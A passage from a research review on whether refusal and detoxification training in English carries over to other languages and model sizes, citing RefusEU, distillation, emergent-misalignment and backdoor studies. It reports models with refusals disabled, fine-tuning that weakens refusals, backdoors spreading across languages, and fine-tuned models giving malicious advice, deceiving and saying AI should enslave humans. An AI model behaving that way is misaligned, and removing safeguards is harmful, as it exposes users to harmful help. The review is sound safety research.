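Some standards also differ between cultures, so a reward model could apply its English standards consistently in another language and still be wrong. Wu and colleagues assume that a good English answer is still good in translation, and they expect less transfer where this isn't true. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduces a benchmark for such cases, covering ten cultures.

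To test whether a policy model has learned a goal that transfers across languages, researchers would have to reward it in only one language and then examine its answers in others. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) does this for reasoning, training nine base models by reinforcement learning in one of eleven languages at a time. The improvements carried over strongly to most other languages, but less so to Swahili and Telugu, and English was often not the best language to train in. For harmful content, the closest equivalent is English-only DPO to reduce toxicity or teach refusal, because it changes the policy model itself without target-language examples.

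## Refusal and detoxification trained in English only

Krasnodębska and colleagues used only English examples to train two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests, then tested them in 11 other languages. The larger model gave harmful answers in low-resource languages almost three times as often as the smaller one. If size caused this difference, it would contradict the prediction that larger models transfer behaviors more completely, but the two models also differed in several other ways.

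### The RefusEU experiments

The RefusEU dataset covers six languages labeled high-resource (English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese) and six labeled low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). Language models wrote the harmful questions directly in each language, using a list of 14 crime categories and ten styles, such as role play or slang. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a refusal to each question, and a copy of that model modified not to refuse wrote a harmful answer. Two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, filtered the results and also judged the final tests, so any blind spot they share could affect both the training data and the scores.

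The researchers started from public copies of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B in which the internal activity that triggers refusal had been disabled. On average, these models gave harmful answers to more than half of the test prompts. The researchers then used DPO to train each model on four mixes of languages, with 2,889 preference pairs per language. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) in each group of languages.

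| Model | Training pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact Llama 3.1 | – | 2.02% | 18.49% | 1.61% | 4.42% |
| Refusals removed | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
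| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

Among the intact models, the larger one was much safer in low-resource languages. The paper also reports a second set of scores for these models, which differs in places (for example, the 8B model's score in Polish is 13.21% instead of 2.25%). The larger model is safer on that set too, averaging about 5% in low-resource languages compared with about 22% for the smaller model.

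After English-only training, the order was reversed. In English, the ASR fell from 74.71% to 0.94% in the 8B model and from 81.14% to 0.05% in the 70B model. The transfer ratios for the low-resource languages are therefore

8B: [(58.99 − 3.29) / 58.99] ÷ [(74.71 − 0.94) / 74.71] = 0.944 / 0.987 ≈ 0.96

70B: [(68.69 − 9.06) / 68.69] ÷ [(81.14 − 0.05) / 81.14] = 0.868 / 0.999 ≈ 0.87

Both ratios are high. The new training used only English examples but removed most of the harmful answers in other languages, so the models did not learn to refuse only in English. In the five high-resource languages other than English, the ratio is about 0.98 at both sizes.

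The difference between the model sizes nearly disappears when the falls are measured in percentage points. The low-resource fall was then 76% of the English fall in the 8B model and 74% in the 70B model. Slovak and Slovenian account for about 80% of the gap between the two models' low-resource averages, while the rates in Polish and Czech are similar in both models.

### Does the larger model transfer less?

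The 8B model often stopped answering in the language of the prompt, which makes its low ASR harder to interpret. The next table shows both measures after English-only training.

| Language | 8B, ASR | 8B, answers in that language | 70B, ASR | 70B, answers in that language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 2.04% | 75.9% | 2.12% | 100.0% |
| Czech | 2.41% | 40.8% | 3.19% | 100.0% |
| Slovak | 3.63% | 23.4% | 13.54% | 99.4% |
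| Slovenian | 2.09% | 43.7% | 19.80% | 100.0% |
| Lithuanian | 3.41% | 57.7% | 8.21% | 100.0% |
| Latvian | 6.16% | 53.2% | 7.50% | 100.0% |

Counting only safe answers in the user's own language would put the 70B model far ahead of the 8B model. The 8B model answered Slovak prompts in Slovak just 23.4% of the time, so at most 23.4% of its answers were both safe and in Slovak. For the 70B model, 86.5% of the answers were safe and 99.4% were in Slovak, so at least 85.9% were both. Across the six low-resource languages, at most 49% of the 8B model's answers were both safe and in the user's language, compared with at least 90% of the 70B model's.

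An English refusal of a Slovak request still shows that the decision to refuse carried over. But the 8B model may have had an easier task, because if it switched mostly to English, it could reuse the refusals it had just learned, whereas the 70B model had to refuse in Slovak. Krasnodębska and colleagues also warn that making a small model respond in the user's language can reduce its safety.

The 8B model also became much worse at ordinary tasks in these languages. The researchers gave each model 50 harmless prompts per language, such as requests to rephrase a sentence, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. English-only training lowered the 8B model's average correctness score in low-resource languages from 2.05 to 1.14, barely above the minimum. The 70B model's score fell from 4.15 to 3.48. These scores are uncertain because parts of the published results for correctness and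 fluency are identical, which suggests a copying error. The 8B model's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed, so it had probably not lost its knowledge of these languages. It may have been replying in the wrong language or refusing harmless requests. The training data contained only harmful questions, so the model saw no examples of requests it should not refuse.

The intact 8B model, unlike the stripped copy, answered in the language of the prompt at least 98.6% of the time in every language, so small size alone does not explain the switch away from the user's language. The problem began when someone removed the refusals, before any English-only training. The stripped 70B copy did not have this problem. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not make either stripped copy, and the two have different public names and possibly different histories.

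The training setups also differed. The researchers used the same learning rate and the same number of examples per processor for both models, but twice as many processors for the 70B model. If each processor handled separate examples, the 70B model learned from 48 pairs at a time and the 8B model from 24, so the 70B model would have had about 180 updates on the English data and the 8B model about 360. The harmful answers in the dataset also came from the stripped 70B model, so the 70B model learned to avoid its own typical answers while the 8B model learned to avoid another model's.

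Each model was trained only once on each mix, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Adding a language to the training data sometimes appeared to make the model less safe in that language. The 70B model's ASR in Polish was 8.25% after training on every language except English, but 2.12% after training on English alone. The 8B model's ASR in Slovak was 9.23% after training on all 12 languages, but 3.63% after training on English alone. These unexplained differences of five or six points are about as large as the gap between the 8B and 70B models.

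Both models may also have retained some of Meta's safety training. Disabling refusal doesn't erase everything a model learned about harmful requests, and English examples may partly revive refusals that Meta had taught in other languages. That would make transfer from English look more complete than it is. Retained training can't fully explain the result for the 8B model, which ended up far safer in low-resource languages than the intact version. But Meta also had to keep the intact version useful, whereas the new training rewarded only refusal.

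RefusEU is therefore weak evidence that larger models transfer refusals less well, but better evidence that size alone does not guarantee complete transfer. The 70B model gave almost no harmful answers in English, yet it still answered about one in five harmful Slovenian requests. The classifiers judged those answers harmful, so the model probably understood most of the requests.

### More languages or more data?

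Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough for safety in other languages. Their 70B results support this: training on all 12 languages lowered the attack success rate in low-resource languages from 9.06% to 0.77%. But the 12-language mix had 12 times as much data as the English set, and training on the same number of English pairs (34,668) might have produced some of the improvement. A mix of six high-resource languages lowered the rate to 5.18% without any low-resource examples, but it also had six times as much data as the English set.

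A fairer comparison would spread the same 2,889 pairs across the 12 languages, about 240 in each. Shaham and colleagues kept the total fixed like this when they studied instruction following, and found that a few languages were enough to improve transfer.

At 8B, the balanced mix had the highest average ASR of the four mixes across all 12 languages (3.52%), contrary to the advantage the paper's text claims for it. English-only training had the second lowest (2.52%). However, the model trained on the balanced mix answered in the user's language more often in most of the low-resource languages. Its correctness also fell less in those languages, averaging 1.71 compared with 1.14 for the English-only model. By those measures, the English-only model was less useful, though it gave fewer harmful answers.

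Transfer also works in the other direction. Training on the 11 other languages lowered the English ASR to 2.50% in the 8B model and 2.36% in the 70B model.

Refusal training in dozens of languages may still work less well in other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B on refusals in 43 languages and tested it in 16 more. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 3.1% to 1.4% in the trained languages other than English and from 5.0% to 3.2% in the new ones. These are proportional falls of 55% and 36%, so the fall in the new languages was about 0.66 times that in the trained ones. This ratio is unstable because the starting rates were low, and the falls in percentage points were almost equal.

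### Which language to train in

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the stripped 8B model separately on each of the 12 languages. English was the best source language overall, followed by French. The table shows eight of these runs. The last two columns are averages over the low-resource languages, excluding the training language if it is one of them.

| Training language | ASR in that language | ASR in low-resource languages | Answers in the language of the prompt |
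|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.94% | 3.3% | 49% |
| French | 1.14% | 3.5% | 16% |
| German | 1.21% | 7.7% | 13% |
| Spanish | 0.79% | 11.8% | 44% |
| Italian | 4.71% | 14.5% | 83% |
| Portuguese | 4.86% | 16.9% | 77% |
| Lithuanian | 4.96% | 15.6% | 7% |
| Latvian | 8.07% | 23.4% | 28% |

Among the six high-resource languages, the models that stayed in the user's language most often were also the least safe. The models trained in Italian and Portuguese did so in about four out of five cases, but had ASRs of around 15%. The model trained in French had an ASR of only 1.38% on Slovenian prompts, but gave just 3.4% of its answers to them in Slovenian. This fits the idea that the 8B model refuses more easily after switching languages, though six cases can't establish it. The model trained in English did better than this pattern would suggest. The one trained in Lithuanian did much worse, because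 it rarely stayed in the user's language and still gave many harmful answers.

Transfer between two languages is not symmetrical. Training in English left an ASR of 6.16% in Latvian, whereas training in Latvian left an ASR of 35.00% in English. In Latvian and six other languages, training in English even worked better than training in the language itself. Uneven data quality may explain part of this. In a manual check of 100 pairs per language, the answer the model should learn to avoid was actually harmful in 93 of the English pairs but only 63 of the Latvian ones. However, the French data also had only 63 such pairs, and training in French still transferred well.

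Training in one language often transfers well to a related one. Spanish training left an attack success rate of 1.93% in Portuguese, and Portuguese training left 2.07% in Spanish. Slovak training worked best in Czech, at 4.61%, slightly better than in Slovak. But Italian training left 12.36% in Spanish, while German training left only 3.36%, so relatedness isn't a reliable guide to choosing a source language.

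### Reducing toxic text with English examples

Detoxification trains a model to produce less abusive or obscene text. Li and colleagues trained models with DPO on English pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, then gave them the openings of toxic passages in 17 languages. Each model continued each opening 25 times, and Perspective, an automatic scorer, rated every continuation. The table shows the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

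| Model | Training method | Before | After | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | All parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% | 92% |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | All parameters | 45.6% | 6.3% | 86% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | Adapters | 49.2% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Adapters | 55.5% | 21.4% | 61% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Adapters | 64.2% | 20.1% | 69% |
| Aya 23 (8B) | Adapters | 56.8% | 23.2% | 59% |

Toxicity fell substantially in every model. For mGPT and BLOOM, this is cleaner evidence of transfer than the RefusEU results, because these models had no earlier safety training that the English examples could have reactivated. But the averages combine English with the other languages, so they can't be used to calculate a transfer ratio.

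The smaller models improved more, but the training method could explain this, since the researchers used adapters for all the larger ones. To test this, they trained BLOOM 1.7B once with adapters and once with full fine-tuning, using the same settings and number of steps. The adapter version remained more toxic, so the method alone can produce a difference in the same direction as the one between the two BLOOM sizes. Without a 7.1B model trained with full fine-tuning, we can't tell how much of that difference comes from size.

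The training also seems to have made the text less fluent. The perplexity of mGPT's text, which measures how unpredictable it is to a separate language model, rose from 18.74 to 23.68. Part of the rise may come from successful detoxification, because a polite continuation of an abusive passage is less natural than an abusive one. BLOOM 7.1B kept its scores on knowledge and reasoning tests in the four languages the researchers checked.

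### Neurons that promote toxic words in many languages

Li and colleagues explain the transfer through neurons that respond to toxic text in several languages. In each layer of the model, one component can be written as a sum over its neurons:

output = Σⱼ aⱼ · vⱼ, where aⱼ = g(kⱼ · x)

Here x represents the activations for the text so far. The list kⱼ determines which patterns the neuron responds to, g turns the strength of the match into the neuron's activity aⱼ, and vⱼ determines which words become more likely when the neuron is active. If English and Korean insults both match kⱼ, and vⱼ promotes insults in both languages, training that lowers aⱼ in English will also reduce insults in Korean.

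To find such neurons in mGPT, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic English comments from the model's activations. They picked the 100 neurons whose vⱼ best matched the classifier and kept the 36 that were active when the model continued toxic English openings. Several of these neurons promoted related words in different languages, such as sexual terms in English, Russian, Spanish and Malay.

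Changing the activity of these neurons changed the text in every language tested. Suppressing all 36, out of 196,608 in the model, lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activity of four of them made the model continue neutral openings such as "I want to" with obscene text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. DPO training in English had a similar effect to suppression because it made the 36 neurons less active in all the languages.

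This is good evidence that mGPT produces toxic text in different languages partly through the same mechanism. The evidence is incomplete, though, because many of the 36 neurons promote words with no clear toxic theme. The detailed analysis also covers only this one small model, so it doesn't show whether larger models share more of these neurons across languages.

The researchers then tested whether the similarity of a model's activations across languages could predict transfer. Using 200 toxic openings in English and their counterparts in another language, they measured how often the activations for an opening in that language identified the matching English one. This retrieval accuracy correlated with the fall in toxicity at 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 in the two BLOOM models, and 0.78 in Llama 2.

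Retrieval accuracy could help a developer find the languages where English training is most likely to fall short. But a correlation of 0.73 accounts for only about half of the variation, and other properties of the languages could explain the correlation. In mGPT, toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in its pretraining data. The result compares languages within one model, so it doesn't show that a larger model with higher retrieval accuracy would transfer more.

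### When safety fine-tuning fails or backfires

Detoxification does not always transfer as well as it did with DPO. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning on 300 non-toxic sentences in one language at a time. With Aya Expanse 8B, Spanish training lowered the average toxicity score by 10.41 points from a baseline of 23.05, and German training by 9.31, but English training raised it by 1.97 and Hindi training by 9.57.

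English training appears to have raised toxicity slightly even in English, so the English result probably reflects the lack of any improvement to transfer rather than a failure of transfer. The scores for individual target languages are uncertain because the column labels in the published results don't match the paper's list of languages. Li and colleagues used about 80 times as many examples, and their pairs contrasted toxic text with an alternative, whereas polite sentences alone don't show a model what to avoid.

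Safety training can also transfer poorly between two well-resourced languages. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (Wu and Brandao, 2026) compared English-only supervised fine-tuning with training in both English and Italian, using small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian, and it made some models worse. Adding Italian data did not reliably fix this, since bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other methods. Changing the prompt was generally effective.

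Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing refusals. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher". In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They trained three students on its answers to about 28,000 XSafety prompts in ten languages, then tested them on MultiJail. The last column of the table shows a second experiment, which used only the teacher's plain refusals.

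| Student | ASR before | ASR after training on all answers | ASR after training on plain refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increase for Llama was not statistically significant, but the other two were. The teacher had an ASR of only 3.1%, so the students did not simply copy its failures. About a third of its answers were careful discussions of sensitive topics instead of plain refusals. Training on these answers may have led the students to engage with harmful prompts without the judgment that kept the teacher's answers safe. Removing these answers from the training data reversed the increase in ASR in two students and reduced it in the third.

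The training data included no Swahili or Javanese, so those languages provide a small test of transfer. Llama's ASR fell by about 3 percentage points in both. Before training, Qwen3 gave unusable answers to 87% of the Swahili prompts. After training, it gave fewer unusable answers in both languages and correspondingly more harmful ones. This resembles the step from the small to the medium model in the earlier hypothetical example, where a model learns to answer before it learns to refuse, except that here the change came from fine-tuning a model of fixed size.

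Zhang and colleagues also distilled into larger students, and the results show no consistent effect of size. The ASR rose by 0.85 points in Qwen3 14B, less than in Qwen3 8B. But it rose by 8.43 points in Llama 2 13B, much more than in Llama 3 8B, which is smaller but newer.

For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the language of that reasoning may also matter. Al Sahili (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in the user's language. The training examples paired harmful requests with careful reasoning and a refusal. On one benchmark, the average safety rate across English and four other languages rose from 37.4% to 66.0% with English examples, to 80.5% with translated prompts, and to 82.6% with translated prompts and reasoning. English-only training achieved about 63% of the largest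 improvement. Translating the prompts produced most of the rest, so this small project only slightly supports the idea that the reasoning must also be in the target language.

### Why toxic text may be easier to suppress than harmful help

Li and colleagues contrast their results with earlier research in which refusals transferred poorly. One possible reason for the difference is that detoxification and refusal require different things of a model. A toxic continuation often depends on particular words, and the neurons that promote those words can be shared between languages. Training can reduce toxicity just by making these neurons less active. The model can still continue the passage in the same language and doesn't need to produce a new kind of answer.

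A request for help with forging a passport may contain no offensive words, so a model has to understand the request, recognize the harm and respond with a refusal. Miao and colleagues argue that refusals learned in a high-resource language reach other languages through internal pathways that are only partly shared. If so, a model could represent a toxic word the same way in two languages but connect harm to refusal less strongly in one of them.

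The tests may also exaggerate the contrast. Perspective supports only high- and mid-resource languages, so Li and colleagues could not test detoxification in languages such as Zulu, where the early refusal tests found the largest gaps. The refusal tests used released models whose training data was not disclosed, whereas RefusEU shows that refusals can transfer well when researchers control the training.

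The RefusEU experiments also allow refusal and toxicity reduction to be compared within a single model, because Krasnodębska and colleagues tested the 8B model on two toxicity benchmarks after English-only refusal training. The transfer ratio for refusals is about 0.97 across the 11 languages other than English. For toxicity, the ratio is about 1.01 across the same languages on RTP-LX, the benchmark used in the detoxification experiments, and about 0.85 on PolygloToxicityPrompts, which covers seven of them. Toxicity reduction therefore transferred slightly better than refusal on one benchmark and worse on the other, which gives no consistent sign that toxicity is easier to reduce across languages. This comparison can't settle the question, because the model was trained on refusals, not toxic text, and often switched languages.

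## Unwanted behaviors that spread from one training language to others

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe as well as safer, and harmful changes also carry over between languages. They often seem to carry over more readily than refusals do, but differences in what researchers train and how they measure the results could explain much of this apparent gap.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and said that AI should enslave humans.

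*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 workshop study by Joana da Matta, Anu Adesina and colleagues, tested whether such misbehavior also spreads across languages. The researchers used Tiny Aya, a family of Cohere models with 3.35 billion parameters that covers more than 70 languages. They fine-tuned the models on insecure text in English, then tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, to varying degrees.

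The models' activations also showed signs of a shared "misalignment direction". Transfer was strongest in the languages whose representations overlapped most with this direction, as the toy model of refusal training would predict. But the sample was only eight languages, and the models may also understand the high-overlap languages better, which could explain the stronger transfer. A stronger test would remove the direction and check whether misbehavior falls in Yoruba as well as in English.

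The study's abstract gives no rates for individual languages, and the full paper was not yet public when Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) described the project in July. The result shows that misalignment can spread from English, but it doesn't provide a transfer ratio to compare with those for refusal training.

Misalignment rates for Tiny Aya would need careful interpretation because the model often gives confused answers. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes testing it with harmful prompts that mix two languages, such as English and Hindi. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the model refused 66% of them. About another 30% of its replies were confused, such as translations of the prompt or answers in the wrong language. A test with only safe and unsafe categories would have rated the model 96% safe. If Tiny Aya also gives confused answers in Yoruba, a low misalignment rate there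 might mean only that the answers made little sense.

### Emergent misalignment and model size

Larger models seem more prone to emergent misalignment, but the evidence comes mainly from a few very large ones. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings. One opening was about what the writer would do after a betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

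Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, and the gap between the two copies' scores was the measure of emergent misalignment. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, showed a significant gap in both training runs. The gap averaged 3.74 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and about 1.1 for Qwen3-235B. Three other open models showed a significant gap in one run. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the gap was 0.67, but Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that it comes mainly from the models above 200 billion parameters.

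The apparent threshold at 200 billion parameters depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they trained became significantly misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. Misalignment in the much smaller Tiny Aya is therefore not surprising. GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model showed the strongest effect among the models Betley and colleagues tested. In an earlier study that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, misalignment tended to decrease with size among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but the trend was not statistically significant.

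Training progress may explain part of the trend. In the code experiments, models had learned an average of 93% of the task before misalignment appeared, and stopping early often avoided it. If larger models learn the task in fewer steps, they spend more of a fixed-length training run in the stage where misalignment develops.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) is better suited to isolating the effect of size because it tests several models from each of the Qwen and Gemma families. But it covers only models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so it can't test the apparent threshold. Neither its comparison of sizes nor Schreiber and Goldstein's shows whether misalignment learned in English transfers more fully to other languages in larger models. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the Tiny Aya experiment at several sizes and check that the English effect was equally strong in each.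 Otherwise, a large model could misbehave more in Yoruba simply because it misbehaves more in every language.

### Harmless data can also weaken refusals

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did vary language and model size together, but they used harmless training data. They took 1,000 ordinary English prompts and answers, checked that none concerned safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned six models on one language at a time, using a model of about 1 billion parameters or less and one of 3 to 4 billion from each of the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

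They measured safety by recording how often each model complied with the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. They tested every model in English and in the language of its fine-tuning data. The table shows some of the results for the small models, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Fine-tuning language | English requests, before | English requests, after | Requests in that language, before | Requests in that language, after |
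|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | – | – |
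| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Fine-tuning on harmless Hindi examples weakened Gemma's English refusals more than fine-tuning on harmless English examples did. Hindi training made Llama comply with harmful requests more often in English but less often in Hindi. Qwen complied with fewer harmful requests in every case shown, but also with fewer harmless ones, which suggests that fine-tuning had damaged the model.

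Gemma 3 4B had the largest proportional rise in compliance with harmful requests. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. But fine-tuning it in languages other than English generally lowered its compliance with harmful English requests, so a developer who tested it only in English could have concluded that it had become safer.

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that training in other languages usually amplifies the effects of English training. In two-thirds of cases, compliance in the fine-tuning language rose by a larger factor than English compliance did after English training, but low starting rates inflate these factors. For example, Hindi training multiplied Gemma 3 1B's Hindi compliance by 2.5, while English training multiplied its English compliance by 2.2, yet the Hindi rise was smaller in percentage points (25 compared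 with 35).

The changes also depend on how strongly the training alters the model. With a weaker setting, English training raised English compliance in Gemma 3 1B to 44.1%, compared with 65.5% under the stronger setting. In Llama 3.2 1B, English compliance barely moved, from 34.5% to 35.0%. Hindi training slightly raised Llama's Hindi compliance under the weaker setting but lowered it under the stronger one.

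A developer could not have detected these shifts from general ability scores, and a stable score does not show that refusals are intact. On a short version of the MMLU exam, Gemma 3 1B's scores tended to rise along with its compliance, while Llama 3.2 1B's scores fell as its compliance rose. In Gemma 3 4B and both Qwen models, compliance generally fell while exam scores rose or stayed the same.

The amount of internal change was no better at predicting changes in compliance. The researchers measured the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless English prompts, similar to d_en in the toy model, before and after training. English training changed this difference the most in five of the six models, but often changed compliance the least. Smaller changes in the difference went with larger increases in compliance in both Llama models, but with more refusals in Gemma 3 4B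 and Qwen3 4B. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so the difference may also reflect style or topic.

Compliance changed less in the 3- to 4-billion-parameter models than in the smallest ones. Hawkins and colleagues also report that the amount of online text in a language mattered less in larger models. In tests in the fine-tuning language, the correlation between the amount of text and the change in compliance fell from 0.70 in Gemma 3 1B to 0.23 in the 4B version, and it fell less in Llama and Qwen. But in tests in English, the correlation rose with size in Llama and Qwen. With only nine languages, these estimates are too uncertain to establish a trend.

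The study also doesn't test English-trained models in the other eight languages, which is the direction of transfer that matters most for safety training done in English. It does test the reverse, whether changes made in other languages reach English.

### Does damage spread more readily than protection?

The clearest cases of spread come from deliberate attacks. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Poppi, Yong and colleagues, 2024) found that harmful fine-tuning in one language weakened refusals in many others. *TUBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that unwanted behaviors implanted in some languages spread to others. Its tests included BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and the spread appeared to be greater in larger models. This could be because larger models share more between languages, or because they learn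 the implanted behavior more thoroughly in the training language.

English-only refusal training on RefusEU also carried over well, even to low-resource languages, so these attacks may not mean that harmful behavior spreads across languages more readily than safety training does.

A direct test would train some copies of one model to give harmful answers and others to refuse, using equal amounts of English data, and then compare both groups in the same languages. Without such a test, it is hard to tell a real asymmetry from differences between the experiments.

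### Breaking a shared mechanism

One reason to expect a real asymmetry is that breaking an existing mechanism may be easier than building one. If every language relies on the same mechanism for refusal, damaging it through English training affects them all. To build refusal in a new language, training must connect that language's representation of harm to the mechanism strongly enough to trigger refusal.

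A small extension of the toy model shows how this could happen. Let s be the strength of the harm signal in a language and g be how strongly that signal drives refusal in every language. The model refuses when g × s is above 5. Suppose s is 10 in English and 6 in Zulu.

| Situation | g | English score | Zulu score | Refuses in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1 | 10 | 6 | Both |
| After harmful English training | 0.4 | 4 | 2.4 | Neither |
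| No refusal training | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| After English refusal training | 0.6 | 6 | 3.6 | English only |

Any reduction in g that stops refusals in English also stops them in Zulu, where the signal s is weaker. But refusal training can raise g enough to produce refusals in English without raising it enough for Zulu. This asymmetry arises even though the two languages share the mechanism completely. The assumption that s is weaker in Zulu is plausible, since Aziz and colleagues found weaker harm signals in low-resource languages.

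The example also predicts that mild damage will appear first in low-resource languages. At g = 0.8, the model would still refuse in English but not in Zulu. Hawkins and colleagues' results don't clearly fit this prediction, since compliance in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B rose more in languages with more online text. But each of those figures comes from a model trained and tested in the same language, so language affected both the training and the result.

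The evidence is mixed on whether emergent misalignment results from fine-tuning that breaks existing safeguards. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, even after accounting for size. But Owain Evans, a coauthor of the original study, reported in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that base models, which have no safety training to undo, show the same effect and even become more misaligned than instruction-tuned ones under the same test. Schreiber and Goldstein also saw misalignment in the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, but the average gap was about half that of the instruction-tuned version.

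Fine-tuning may instead strengthen a general pattern of bad behavior that the model learned in pretraining. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trace the effect to internal features associated with a persona, or kind of character. If a model has one representation of a villain for all languages, fine-tuning on English examples could make it act like a villain in Hindi too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* adds that models can learn the narrow bad task without the general pattern, but that learning the general pattern is a more stable and efficient solution.

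Simplicity alone doesn't explain why bad behavior would spread across languages more readily than refusal, though. If "behave badly" is simpler than "behave badly in English", then "refuse harmful requests" should also be simpler than "refuse harmful requests in English". Bad behavior would spread more readily only if pretraining had prepared the model better for it than for refusal.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly alternated harmful and corrective fine-tuning. Models appeared to recover rapidly from emergent misalignment, but this effect largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in response length. Misalignment also depended heavily on superficial features of the data, so comparing the effects of harmful and protective training requires datasets matched in length and style.

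### Simpler behaviors and different measures

Implanted behaviors may also spread more easily because they are simpler. A model can produce a fixed output without judging harm, but to refuse usefully it must separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A fair comparison would therefore pair a fixed harmful output with an equally fixed safe one. In the RefusEU experiments, the stripped 8B model refused across languages but became worse at harmless tasks, which hints that simple safe behavior spreads well too.

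Measurement alone can produce an asymmetry. In the hypothetical example below, harmful training raises a model's attack success rate (ASR), and safety training then exactly reverses the increase.

| Training | English ASR | Zulu ASR | Transfer ratio | Zulu change as a share of the English change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2% → 80% | 40% → 80% | 0.03 | 51% |
| Safety | 80% → 2% | 80% → 40% | 0.51 | 51% |

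Measured in percentage points, the harmful and protective changes are the same size. Looking only at the final rates makes damage look as if it spread completely, since both languages end at 80%, and protection look as if it spread poorly, since Zulu ends at 40% and English at 2%. The transfer ratio makes damage look like the one that spread poorly, because the harmful change in English starts from just 2% and is therefore very large in proportion. Studies of damage and protection are comparable only if they report the rates before and after training in every language.

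## How shared multilingual representations change with model size

Fine-tuning experiments rarely isolate the effect of model size, so researchers have also looked inside models for signs that larger ones share more of their representations between languages. The most direct evidence comes from two Anthropic projects, one that tested four model sizes with only two prompts and one that compared only two models. Other studies have found shared representations in much smaller models and suggest that training data matters as well as size.

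### How English texts influence Korean and Turkish answers

An influence function estimates how a model's answer would change if its training data included an extra copy of a particular text. Retraining the model with and without each text would be far too expensive. The estimate uses gradients instead, which show how a quantity would change if each parameter changed slightly:

influence of text z on an answer ≈ −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

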